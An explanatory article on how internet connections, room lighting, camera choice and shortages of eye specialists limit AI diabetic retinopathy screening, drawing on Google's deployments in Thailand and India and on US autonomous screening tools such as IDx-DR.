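# How Internet Access, Screening Rooms and Specialist Shortages Limit AI Eye Screening in Clinics

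## What an AI eye-screening tool needs from a clinic

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar harms the smallest vessels, which start to leak or close up. In the advanced stage, proliferative DR, abnormal new vessels grow from the retina. They can bleed into the eye or scar the retina, and a person can suddenly lose most of their sight. In diabetic macular oedema, fluid thickens the macula, the central part of the retina that sees fine detail, and vision may worsen more slowly. According to a 2026 review in the journal Retinal Physician, 589 million people were living with diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have DR.

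DR often causes no symptoms until sight is at risk, so health services screen people who still see well. *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization's European office, reports that untreated proliferative DR carries about a 40% risk of severe vision impairment within two years, and that appropriate treatment halves that risk. The main treatments are laser and eye injections of drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow and leak. England set up a national screening programme in the early 2000s, and by 2009–10 DR was no longer the leading cause of blindness among its working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, better diabetes care over the same years may explain part of the change.

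### Where the software fits

Screening is a series of jobs. Someone finds people with diabetes and invites them to be screened. A nurse or technician takes a fundus photograph, which shows the retina through the pupil. A grader, who is trained to read these photographs but is not necessarily a doctor, looks for signs of disease. Someone then tells patients their results and refers those who need it to an eye clinic, where an ophthalmologist (a medical eye doctor) examines them and treats those whose disease is advanced enough to need it.

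AI software does some or all of the grader's job. It analyses the photograph and reports that the patient should go to an eye clinic, that the patient can wait for the next routine screening, or that the photograph is too poor to use. Scotland has used software for part of this work since 2012. According to WHO, Scotland's Autograder clears the lowest-risk patients, about 40% of the total, and human graders assess the rest. US regulators have gone further and cleared three tools, LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, the first after a trial in ordinary primary care offices.

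Screening programmes still have to invite patients and follow up referrals. Many countries have no list of everyone with a diabetes diagnosis, so some people are never invited, and programmes often lose patients when one organisation refers them to another. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes this as a change of denominator. Accuracy studies often count only the photographs good enough to grade, whereas a screening programme is responsible for everyone with diabetes in its area.

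Software can give a point-of-screening result, which the patient hears before leaving, whereas a grader in another city will usually reach a decision after the patient has gone home. Whether this works in a particular clinic depends on the internet connection, the room and the camera. The benefit to the patient also depends on the clinicians who provide follow-up care.

### The connection

Before AI, clinics usually screened people who lived far from a specialist by sending photographs of their eyes to be graded elsewhere. Staff photograph patients all day, a computer uploads the images in a batch, and graders read them later. Screeners in England, for example, send their images to central grading sites. This method works well with poor internet because patients don't wait in the clinic for their results.

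A cloud-based tool also sends each photograph to a distant server that runs the software, but the patient stays at the clinic until the result comes back, so upload speed matters more. Suppose staff take two photographs of each eye and each file is 3 megabytes, for a total of 12 megabytes per patient. Uploading them takes about 48 seconds at 2 megabits per second and eight minutes at 0.2 megabits per second. At the slower speed, the photographs for thirty patients take four hours to upload. A clinic that sends its images in batches can do this overnight, but a clinic with a cloud-based tool has to do it while patients wait, and it can't give them results if the connection drops.

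An offline tool runs on a phone or laptop in the clinic, so the clinic does not have to upload photographs. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART)* describes running one such tool, from Medios Technologies, on an iPhone 6. The phone crops each photograph and shrinks it to 512 by 512 pixels. One neural network then checks whether the image is good enough and, if it is not, the software prompts the operator to retake it. Two more networks check for disease, and the software combines their outputs into a single recommendation on whether to refer the patient.

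That early quality check is valuable because, in a batch system, staff may not notice a blurred photograph until the patient has gone home, and the clinic then has to call them back. A cloud-based tool can give the same warning during the visit, but only as fast as the connection allows.

Offline processing also has drawbacks. The software has to be small enough for the device, and the developer has to update every phone instead of one server. The result still has to reach the eye clinic and the patient's record, even if only by paper letter. Central systems are also easier to audit, because a second reader can recheck a sample of the images stored in one place. Chen and Chen count this kind of quality control across many sites among the strengths of centralised services.

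### The room and the camera

A fundus camera has to light and photograph the inside of the eye through the pupil, a small opening that widens by itself in a dim room. The operator lines up and focuses the camera with infrared light, to which the pupil does not react, and then takes the photograph with a visible flash. *Nonmydriatic Fundus Photography* (Mackay and Bruce, 2016) describes this sequence for non-mydriatic cameras, which can work without eye drops.

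A bright room narrows the pupil before the flash goes off, so less of the flash gets in, less of the reflected light gets out, and the image is dark and blurred. Bright room light can also leave a photograph over-exposed at the centre and dark or opaque towards the edges, according to *Taking good retinal images for DR screening* (Tench-Norbal, 2023), written by a nurse who screens and grades for St Lucia's health ministry. Many of these photographs are centred on the macula, so glare there can hide the damage that matters most to sight, while the dark edges can hide bleeding further out.

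Even in a dark room, the camera flash makes the pupil shrink, which spoils the next shot. Mackay and Bruce found that the best pictures come after a pause of 30 to 60 seconds. Taking four photographs per patient this way requires three pauses, or 90 seconds to three minutes of waiting. Staff in a busy clinic will be tempted to skip the pauses. *2-Field Fundus Photography* (2022), an operator's guide for EyeArt, instructs staff to wait for the pupil to recover, alternate between the eyes, and keep the room completely dark, with doors and window coverings closed and monitors turned down.

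Many clinics have no dark room. Staff can instead drape an opaque cover over the patient's head and the front of the camera. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of how AI screening has worked in practice, mentions a project that used light-tight fabric. The same review cites a study in which a trained technician took all the pictures in a dark room, yet only 69% were good enough to analyse.

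Some of the remaining failures come from the patients' eyes. According to WHO, the main cause of failed photographs is cataract, a clouding of the lens, which changes to the room can't fix. Diabetes can also damage the nerves that open the pupil, so the people who most need the photograph tend to have smaller pupils.

Dilation, or widening the pupil with eye drops, helps with small pupils. *Development and Validation of a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Modality*, the plan for a Sri Lankan study, describes a hand-held camera that needs a pupil at least 3.5 mm across. The researchers waited for drops to widen the pupil to 5 or 6 mm, which gives light two to three times the area of a 3.5 mm pupil to pass through. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which reports the study's results, found that the share of people with unusable images of at least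 one eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4% after the drops.

Pupil-dilating drops take time to work and blur the patient's sight, usually for several hours and sometimes for a day, and patients should not drive until it clears. The clinic also needs someone on staff who can give the drops. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* cites a study in which 9.4% of patients declined screening because of the wait and the discomfort. So a clinic that dilates everyone gets better photographs but screens somewhat fewer people. With most non-mydriatic cameras, WHO estimates that 80–90% of patients need no drops, so staff can give them only to the rest.

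Bascaran (2023), in *Key considerations when choosing a retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening*, compares table-top and hand-held cameras. A table-top camera is heavy, costs more, and needs mains power and its own lockable room. But it steadies the patient's head on a chin rest, does much of the focusing automatically and gives more consistent images after little training. A hand-held camera costs less, runs on a battery, and can travel between clinics or photograph a patient in any position. But taking a sharp image with one requires more practice, because both the operator's hand and the patient move.

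Bascaran also gives a minimum field of view of 45° across and 35° high, but the Sri Lankan camera covers only 40°. A buyer who looks first at price and portability can easily choose a camera below the standard that the software or the graders require.

### What a rejected photograph costs

Referable DR is DR severe enough that, under a programme's rules, the patient should go to an eye clinic. A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with referable DR whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without referable DR whom it clears. An ungradable image is too poor for the software or a human grader to give a result. Chen and Chen cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%. Both figures exclude ungradable images, but somebody in the clinic still has to decide what to do with the patients whose images gave no result.

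An invented example illustrates the effect of room lighting. A clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable DR, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the photographs it accepts. The tool can't use the photographs of 10% of patients in a dark room, or 30% in a bright room. In this example, poor photographs are equally common in people with and without the disease, and the clinic refers everyone who gets no result.

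| Out of 1,000 people screened | Dark room | Bright room |
|---|---|---|
| No usable photograph | 100 | 300 |
| Referable DR, flagged | 81 | 63 |
| Referable DR, missed | 9 | 7 |
| No referable DR, flagged by mistake | 81 | 63 |
| No referable DR, cleared | 729 | 567 |
| Total referrals | 262 | 426 |
| People with referable DR among the referrals | 91 | 93 |

Screening in the bright room leads to 164 more referrals to the eye clinic than screening in the other room, and it detects two more cases. The tool's published accuracy would be the same for both rooms.

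A developer could reduce rejections by letting the software grade poorer photographs, but a dark patch could hide a haemorrhage and lead the software to clear someone who needs treatment. A cautious developer therefore sets a strict quality threshold, which is reasonable when most photographs are good. In a badly lit clinic, the same threshold rejects more photographs and lengthens the queue at the hospital. Retinal Physician reports that one such tool's quality threshold rejected between 8% and 39% of images at the Thai clinics that used it.

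Sending the rejected patients home would be worse. The example probably understates the disease among them, since cataract and narrow pupils are more common in older people and in those with long-standing diabetes. Chen and Chen want programmes to decide in advance whether an ungradable result leads to a repeat photograph, eye drops, a human reader or a direct referral. The earlier options in that list are cheaper, and a clinic that can do them during the same visit saves the patient another trip.

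Screening providers can also lower their ungradable rates by finding out why images fail. Ireland's programme requires that fewer than 6.3% of people screened have an ungradable image. WHO reports that when a review found one of the programme's two contractors was doing worse, that contractor audited its failures and changed its practice, and its rate fell from over 14.5% to 6.9%.

### Reading, examining and treating

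The usual argument for AI screening is that eye specialists are scarce, and this is a sound reason to use it for reading photographs. Programmes can train people who are not doctors to grade photographs, and software can do much of the same work. But examining a referred patient generally takes an ophthalmologist. Treatment also requires a laser or drugs, and often a retina specialist, an ophthalmologist with further training in retinal disease. Software can give ophthalmologists more time for patients if they now spend their days reading normal photographs, but it mostly lengthens waiting lists in places with hardly any ophthalmologists.

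The number of patients referred to the eye clinic depends on how severe their disease must be for referral. WHO gives the example of a country where 240 of every 1,000 people screened have some retinopathy: 150 mild, 60 moderate, 20 severe and 10 proliferative. If the programme refers everyone with mild disease or worse, the clinic gets all 240. It gets 90 if referral starts at moderate disease and 30 if it starts at severe disease, but waiting until the severe stage risks finding some people late. Each referred patient may need two or three appointments a year. Macular oedema, which the example leaves out, would add to these numbers.

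Demand for treatment is highest when screening begins, because the first round finds cases that went undetected in earlier years. For a population of one million in which 6% have diabetes, WHO estimates that the first year of screening would identify 1,200 people who need laser treatment and 3,000 who need injections. In later years the figures drop to 300 and 900.

In 2015 the world had about 31.7 ophthalmologists per million people. The average was 3.7 in low-income countries and 76.2 in high-income countries. Individual countries ranged from none in several small Pacific states and 0.4 in Somalia and South Sudan to 183 in Greece. WHO's first-year estimate of 4,200 courses of treatment per million people works out to about 55 per ophthalmologist at the high-income average and more than 1,100 at the low-income average. This comparison is crude, since diabetes is not equally common everywhere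 and many ophthalmologists do not treat retinal disease, but the gap is large enough to remain even after substantial corrections.

The number of ophthalmologists has since grown. *Global eye care workforce 2023 estimates released*, a summary from the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness, gives a total of 275,551 in 2023, or 34 per million people. They are still unevenly distributed. According to the trade magazine Insight, half of the ophthalmologists in the 156 countries surveyed work in six of them.

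National averages also don't show where the doctors are. Sierra Leone had six ophthalmologists for about 8.5 million people in 2025, and *Visible expansion, fragile effective coverage* found that most of the country's trained eye staff were in three towns, Freetown, Bo and Kenema. A patient in a remote district might get a correct result from a phone in a few minutes but still have to travel far to reach someone who could act on it.

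WHO advises countries in this position to build up laser capacity before they expand screening. If advanced disease is common, it advises them to start with a high referral threshold, so that the few specialists see the people closest to losing their sight, and to lower the threshold as capacity grows.

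## Thailand: Google's tool in eleven clinics

Thailand's health ministry set up a national DR screening programme in 2013 and asked each of the country's 13 health regions to screen at least 60% of its people with diabetes. The 2019 paper *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists. Half of these doctors practised in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. In a 2006–07 national survey, 34% of people with diabetes had low vision or blindness in at least one eye.

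Meeting the 60% target means screening 2.7 million people a year. If the 200 retina specialists read all the photographs, each would have to cover 13,500 patients a year, or about 54 every working day, on top of treating people.

Nurses took the photographs and made a first assessment. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, reported that most nurses felt able to tell whether DR was present but did not know how to judge its severity. An ophthalmologist or retina specialist, usually in another place, decided whether to refer the patient. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks of patients and typically got answers one to two weeks later. When a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message instead and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours.

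MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) gives a longer delay, of up to 10 weeks. The two figures are compatible if the longer one includes the time a photograph waited to be sent. A patient photographed at the start of an eight-week batch waits eight weeks for the photograph to be emailed and up to two more for the reply. Much of the worst delay may therefore have come from saving up photographs. Sending them every day would have shortened it without new software, if the ophthalmologists had time to read them as they arrived.

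### Eight months of watching nurses work

Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA) is cloud-based software that can in principle return a result in less than 10 minutes. Its CE mark, the European certificate for medical devices, also covered its use in Thailand. Google and the Thai health ministry studied how it worked in ordinary care by putting it into clinics where nurses were already screening patients.

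Over eight months, Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the visits ran alongside a separate study of the tool's performance, whose patients had agreed to close observation and medical supervision. Fieldwork of this kind is good for finding out what goes wrong and why, but much weaker for estimating how often the same things would happen across a whole country. Google employed most of the researchers, so they had little reason to exaggerate the tool's problems.

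Some nurses hoped to learn from the software by comparing their own readings with its results. Others wanted support in arguments with doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared little whether a person or a machine read their photographs.

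Google had trained the software on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. In the Thai clinics, it rejected more than a fifth. Lighting varied between clinics, and nurses often took photographs in conditions that did not suit the camera. A nurse who photographs dozens of patients an hour also has at most two and a half minutes for each one. Waiting for the pupil to reopen between flashes would take most or all of that time, so a nurse who followed the camera manual would have fallen behind within the first hour.

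The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of photographs that failed, because each patient needs at least two photographs, one of each eye. If a fifth of all photographs fail, the share of patients who leave without a full result is between one-fifth, if both eyes always fail together, and two-fifths, if they never do. The share also depended on the clinic, since Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% of images for the Thai sites.

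Beede and colleagues describe this as a tension between the image quality the model requires and what clinics with few resources can produce. The software frustrated nurses because it rejected some photographs of eyes that looked healthy to them. They spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted, which made the queue longer.

Slow connections made it longer still. MIT Technology Review reports delays at several clinics and quotes a nurse whose patients had been there since six in the morning, while staff got through only 10 of them in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient. A nurse working at 24 patients an hour would have seen 48 in the same two hours. (A team in Tanzania later decided to avoid cloud-based tools altogether.)

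### A patient whose photograph the software refuses

This patient is invented, but her morning follows the pattern that the researchers and MIT Technology Review describe. She is 62, works on a farm, has no car and lives 100 km from the provincial hospital. She reaches the clinic at six. When her turn comes, the nurse photographs both eyes in a room that is too bright and uploads the images to the server, and the patient waits. The software accepts the image of the left eye but rejects the right. The nurse takes another picture of the right eye, and the software rejects that too. The nurse can see most of the retina in the second picture and finds nothing wrong.

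Under the study's original rules, an ungradable image led automatically to a referral, so the nurse tells the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Because of the lighting, the patient loses a day's pay, pays for the journey and worries about her sight for some weeks. Before the software came, the nurse would have emailed the same two photographs to an ophthalmologist. The answer would have taken weeks, but the patient would have travelled only if the ophthalmologist had seen a reason for it. Patients who foresee such a journey have a reason to decline the test, and the journey is hardest for those who live farthest away.

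Another woman might have clear photographs and advanced disease. She learns the same morning that she needs treatment, when under the old system she could have waited up to 10 weeks. Beede reports that the software let nurses identify such patients confidently and refer them sooner. Whether the clinic benefited overall depended on the proportion of patients like each woman.

The research team could not quickly change the rooms or the software, so it changed the protocol. An eye specialist now reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's medical record and decided whether to refer the patient. In the example, the specialist sees a slightly dark photograph of a retina with no visible damage, reads that the patient's diabetes is recent and well controlled, and asks the clinic to photograph her again at her next visit instead of referring her.

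The number of journeys the change saved depends on how often a person can read photographs the software rejects. The best evidence is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which examined a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from Indian clinics using the same software. The software rejected 947 (20.9%) for DR grading, while a panel of US ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) ungradable. The panel could therefore read at least 351 of the 947 rejected photographs, or 37%. A specialist who also has the patient's record might settle more cases, because the record can show whether the risk is low enough to wait.

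The new rule uses up some of the specialist time that the software was supposed to save, and the patients it protects must again wait for an answer. If 20% of 2.7 million patients a year needed this kind of review, specialists would read 540,000 cases instead of all 2.7 million, so the software would still save most of the reading. The saving would be considerably smaller in a clinic where the software refuses 39% of images.

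Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who founded the company behind the rival tool LumineticsCore, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time, and that an AI tool has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them. The amended protocol allows for that kind of discussion on a small scale.

### The accuracy study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported the results of the study that had run alongside the fieldwork. It took place at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The participants were adults on the national diabetes register who were due for screening. The researchers excluded people already diagnosed with macular oedema or with severe or proliferative DR, people who had had laser treatment or surgery on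 the retina, people with another eye disease that needed an ophthalmologist, and anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. They assessed 7,940 people and included 7,651 in the analysis.

The software gave its reading and referral advice during the visit. As a safeguard, a regional retina specialist also read every image, which is known as over-reading. A panel of three US-certified retina specialists then decided the correct reading, and the researchers scored both the software and the Thai over-readers against it. The main target was vision-threatening DR, which means severe non-proliferative DR, proliferative DR or macular oedema. It is narrower than referable DR, which usually also includes moderate disease.

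| Vision-threatening DR | Software | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |
| Share of positive readings that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The specificities are almost identical, so the software did not find more disease by flagging more people. Out of every 1,000 people with vision-threatening DR, the software would miss 86 and the specialists would miss 152. The paper's abstract gives a p-value of 0.024 for the difference in sensitivity, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 40 if the two were equally sensitive. The intervals around the sensitivities are fairly wide, about what one would expect from 200 people with the disease, so the comparison rests on far fewer cases than the total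 of 7,651 patients suggests.

The tool also lost little or no accuracy when it moved into working clinics. Brant and colleagues list an earlier Thai test in which researchers ran the same software on stored photographs from two rounds of screening. It detected 95.0% of sight-threatening disease in the first round and 90.1% in the second, compared with 91.4% in the live clinics.

The study also reported that 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, received a referral. The reasons were DR, macular oedema, an ungradable image or poor eyesight.

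### Why an accurate tool can slow a clinic down

Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of people the tool classifies correctly, regardless of how long it takes. The nurse who screened 10 patients in two hours could have been using software that classified all 10 correctly.

A strict quality threshold also improves the accuracy figures but leaves more patients without a result. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set ARDA's quality check to protect the accuracy of the disease reading that follows. Somebody who sees only the accuracy figures will think the stricter version is better, but the nurse who has to explain the refusals may well prefer a looser one.

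Correct results also create work for nurses. When images are graded in batches, referrals reach the clinic weeks later, a few patients at a time. Because the results at these sites were immediate, nurses had to tell nearly one patient in three, during a busy morning, that they needed to go to an eye clinic, then answer their questions and arrange the visit. This isn't a fault in the software, but a clinic that bases its staffing on the time it takes to photograph an eye will not have allowed time for these conversations.

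During the trial, a regional specialist also read every image, so the software did not reduce the specialists' reading. This was a sensible precaution with a new tool, but it meant the study could measure only how accurately the software read images, not how much specialist time it would save.

### Yuan and Lee's objections

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study with a comment, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, by Yuan and Lee (2022), who both worked in the University of Washington's ophthalmology department. They accepted the accuracy results but questioned most of the conclusions people might draw from them.

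They began with the benefits to care, which they called "implied but unproven". An immediate result might persuade more patients to attend the eye clinic, and software might free graders for other work and judge image quality more consistently than a hurried person. They were right that the effect on attendance was unproven. The study's headline results count how many people were referred, but patients benefit only if they go. Beede's report of quicker referrals comes from nurses and concerns the referral itself, not attendance. Testing whether same-day results increase attendance required comparing patients who got them with patients who did not, and researchers in Tanzania and Rwanda later did this in randomised trials.

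The Thai evidence on whether the tool frees graders is thin, for the reason already given. The Indian results on image quality are mixed. The software applies the same threshold to every photograph, but that threshold was stricter than the ophthalmologists', which put patients at a disadvantage.

Yuan and Lee also objected that the study did not define the workflow in which the tool would run. The regional over-readers were retina specialists, but the national programme's ordinary graders are not, so a partly automated service that used those graders might not match the study's specificity. The study's own figures also show that results depend heavily on the human reader's role.

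Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with usable photographs, 100 of whom have vision-threatening DR, and the software and specialists are as accurate as in the Thai study. A programme could let the software decide alone. It could have a specialist check only the patients the software flags, and refer those the specialist also flags. Or it could have a specialist check only the patients the software clears, and refer anyone flagged by either. The table assumes that the software and the specialist make mistakes independently of each other.

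| Out of 1,000 people screened | Vision-threatening cases referred (of 100) | People referred without it | Patients a specialist must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 91 | 41 | 0 |
| Specialist alone | 85 | 41 | 1,000 |
| Specialist checks those flagged | 78 | 2 | 133 |
| Specialist checks those cleared | 99 | 80 | 867 |

In real clinics the same difficult photographs tend to fool both the software and the specialist, so the last two rows are extremes. Screening would find between 78 and 85 cases if the specialist checks the patients the software flags, and between 91 and 99 if the specialist checks those it clears. Checking flagged patients takes little specialist time and spares almost everyone an unnecessary trip, but it finds fewer cases than the software would alone, because the specialist can only clear patients the software flagged. Checking cleared patients finds nearly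 all cases but saves hardly any specialist time. A country short of specialists will be drawn to checking only flagged patients, which gives up the software's advantage in sensitivity. Yuan and Lee were right that the paper's accuracy figures do not show which design Thailand would get.

Their most serious objection was that better screening might refer people to specialist care that does not exist. As a rough estimate from the study's figures, the programme would refer about 850,000 people a year if Thailand met its target with this software and the referral rate stayed at 31.5%. Spread evenly over 1,500 ophthalmologists, that is 567 each, or two to three extra patients per working day. Half of the ophthalmologists are in Bangkok, though. If every referred patient went to one of the 750 outside the capital, each of those doctors would get about 1,130 a year, or four to five per working day.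 Many of those patients would need more than one appointment. Provincial eye clinics would struggle with this load if it came all at once, but it is not obviously impossible.

Treating the referred patients would be harder than examining them. If one in five needed a retina specialist, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 200 retina specialists would receive 170,000 new patients a year, or 850 each. Many of these patients would need injections or laser sessions over months, so even after the first-year peak, the specialists would have many existing patients to follow. The study also excluded people already diagnosed with advanced disease, who would be in the same waiting rooms. The objection is therefore strong for treatment, though weaker for examination than it first looks.

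Yuan and Lee's remaining complaint was about infrastructure. Thailand had no universal system of electronic health records, connections were slow, operators and cameras caused technical problems, and eye care had no agreed standard for exchanging retinal images and clinical data. These gaps matter under the new rule on ungradable images, which requires a specialist to look at a photograph together with a record that may be held elsewhere. A research team can arrange that by hand for nine or eleven clinics, but a national programme can't.

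They had also asked for a formal analysis of costs and benefits. Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues (2023) partly met that request in *Cost-utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders*, which models screening in Thailand and compares the software with trained graders who are not doctors. This is closer to the choice the Thai programme faces than a comparison with retina specialists. Such a model still needs an outside figure for how many referred patients reach treatment.

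### What Google took from Thailand and India

*Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare*, a *Nature Medicine* paper by Google's own researchers (Virmani, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), describes myths about medical AI that their work in India and Thailand had corrected. Google lists the myths for general readers in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

Most of Google's warnings about developers' mistaken expectations fit the eleven clinics. More training data won't necessarily make a better tool, because the data also have to include the poor photographs that real clinics produce. Good performance under controlled conditions may not carry over to the clinic. Clinics have to change their routine to fit the software, for example in how staff schedule patients and what they explain to them. Google also warns that performance can drift after launch as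 patients or equipment change, so someone has to keep measuring it.

The list is candid for a company describing its own product, but it doesn't include the share of photographs a clinic should expect to lose or the connection speed it needs. Dale Webster of Google was blunter in *From code to clinic*, an interview with SPIE, the professional society for optics. Webster admitted to sometimes getting excited about a technology and then looking for a problem to apply it to, and said that working closely with people who understand healthcare was a lesson learned the hard way.

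*Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* describes an attempt at four Thai centres to use AI to decide which patients to screen first. Between September 2019 and January 2020, the researchers photographed patients who had mild or no DR, and a model predicted who was most likely to get worse. A year later, staff called the patients back in order of predicted risk. The researchers judged the model by whether the people who had developed moderate or worse disease came in the first half of the queue. In a country that can't screen everyone each year, putting the right people first could help more than reading each photograph faster. It also puts much less demand on a clinic's internet connection, since the model can rank patients overnight.

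The advice to keep measuring has mainly produced data from India. Google's partner there is Aravind Eye Hospital, a large eye-care provider based in Madurai, where the software screened its first patient. Brant and colleagues sampled photographs from 45 sites about once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023. Among gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative DR. It graded four of the 146 severe or proliferative cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so the researchers put the rate of clinically important misses at 0%. With only 146 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. In the wider group that includes macular oedema, the software failed to refer 3.7% of cases.

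These are good results, and Google deserves credit for publishing them, since few makers of medical AI publish such data. The weak point, as in Thailand, is the number of photographs the software rejects. Staff at the Indian sites took up to three photographs of each eye and used dilating drops if all three failed, but the software still rejected about a fifth of the sampled photographs. Some of those may have been early attempts that staff later replaced, so the share of patients who left without a result may be lower. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. The average age was 60 in the Thai study and 55 in the Indian sample, so a Thai clinic should expect more rejections than an Indian one even with the same room and camera.

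The Indian programme also kept the rule that Thailand had dropped, and refers anyone with an ungradable eye. The rule is easier to defend at Aravind's vision centres, where an ophthalmologist reviews cases by video link, and at its hospitals, where ophthalmologists examine every patient anyway, so an ungradable photograph often causes the patient little inconvenience. The diabetes clinics offer only the photograph and the software's reading, so patients with ungradable photographs have to travel elsewhere, as they did in Thailand.

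### The tool in 2025 and 2026

ARDA had supported more than 600,000 screenings by late 2024. Brant and colleagues report that all of these took place in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, while Google gives a similar total for the whole world. Either way, most of the software's use has been in India, and the Thai clinics contributed mainly research.

In October 2024, Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announced licences for three companies, Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. Together they aim to deliver 6 million screenings over 10 years at no cost to patients. The companies first had to get approval from regulators in their own countries. Google also said that its work with the Department of Medical Services, the part of the Thai health ministry that runs DR screening, would make it possible for Perceptra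 to bring the model into public hospitals.

Jackie Wang (2025), Google's country director for Thailand, announced that Perceptra's share of the plan is about 1 million screenings. That is 100,000 a year. Wang also said that 6 million Thais have diabetes, so Thailand's target of screening 60% of them each year means screening 3.6 million people. If Perceptra meets its goal, Google's model will do less than 3% of that screening. The goal is modest after so much research, but it is probably realistic.

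Perceptra does have a way into hospitals through its chest X-ray software. A promotional article published in August by the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that 611 Thai hospitals use the software and that the company hopes to reach 887 by the 2027 budget year. These figures don't measure eye screening. An X-ray department already has a machine, a shielded room and trained operators, so the software only has to read the image, whereas a clinic starting eye screening may also have to find a room and a camera.

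Meanwhile, the ministry has gone ahead with AI eye screening on a larger scale than Google's agreement covers. *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, a study registered by Thailand's Department of Medical Services, compares screening by AI with screening by health workers, a comparison that Yuan and Lee found missing in 2022. On 6 November 2026 the ministry signed an agreement with Bayer, a German drug company that sells one of the anti-VEGF eye injections. According to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026), the partners want to develop AI screening for retinal disease and raise the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million. At the referral rate in the 2022 study, screening 4 million people would lead to about 1.26 million referrals to eye clinics.

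## The United States and Australia: cameras in ordinary doctors' offices

Thai nurses were already photographing eyes before Google's software arrived, but in the United States a family doctor usually sends patients with diabetes to an eye specialist for a yearly check. Alice Lorch of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a Boston eye hospital, writes in the magazine Retina Today (2026) that about 40% of people with diabetes miss the recommended examinations. Even people who live near her hospital miss them, because they have no transport, can't take time off work or have children to look after. A camera in the doctor's office saves them the extra trip, if someone there can take a usable photograph.

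Several companies sell these offices autonomous tools, which give a result without a person reading the photographs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, authorised the first, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), in 2018. It cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020. It cleared AEYE Health's AEYE-DS for use with a table-top camera in 2022 and with a hand-held one in 2024.

All three screen for "more than mild" DR, which starts just above the earliest signs of damage and includes macular oedema. This is close to what most programmes call referable DR. IDx-DR is authorised only for adults aged 22 and over with no earlier diagnosis of DR, so staff have to check a patient's record before they use the camera.

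### Training, repeat attempts and eye drops

Before authorising IDx-DR, the FDA wanted evidence from ordinary offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study, which IDx-DR's maker paid for. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care offices recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known DR. At each office, existing staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course. They used a table-top Topcon camera to take two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

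The software checked picture quality within seconds and alerted the operator if it was too low. After three failed attempts, staff gave eye drops, waited until the pupils were 5 mm wide or 30 minutes had passed, and tried up to three more times.

Of the 852 people with a complete expert reading for comparison, only 33 (4%) still had no result from the software after all six attempts. Based on the paper's retry counts, about 530 people got a result on the first attempt, 70 on the second and 26 on the third. The remaining 226 needed drops, and 161 of them got a result on the next attempt.

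A third attempt without drops worked for about one person in ten, while the first attempt with drops worked for seven in ten. The third attempt is still reasonable because it saves up to half an hour for one person in ten, or three minutes on average. That is about as long as it takes to photograph both eyes again with pauses for the pupils to recover. A fourth or fifth attempt without drops would probably waste time.

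Without drops, the offices would have had no result for 226 people, 27% of the total, after three attempts each. Drops cut that share to 4%, so most of the trial's good record on image quality was due to them.

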